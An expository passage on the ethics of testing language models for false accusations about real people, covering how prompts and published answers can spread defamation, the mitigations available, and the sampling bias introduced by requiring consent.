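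Testing a model with real names can spread false accusations. An evaluator who asks "What did Arve Hjalmar Holmen go to prison for?" sends a false accusation about a real person to a company's servers. If the company trains on its users' chats, the name and the crime could end up together in a later model's training text. Publishing the worst answers could have a similar effect, and news coverage of Holmen's case may already have done so.

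Evaluators can avoid most of this. They can ask leading questions only about invented people, convictions that are already widely known, and volunteers who have agreed to that particular question. They can run open models on their own computers and use commercial ones only under terms that rule out training on the prompts. They can publish totals without names or quoted answers. Keeping the volunteers' facts private also protects the test, since a model trained on the test's answers would get their home towns right because it had seen them there.

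Requiring consent makes the sample less representative, though. People who volunteer for a study of chatbots probably appear more on the web than people who don't, and people with old convictions may be reluctant to take part. Asking the model about people without their consent would give a more representative sample, but the evaluator would have to investigate their private lives to find out which answers were true.
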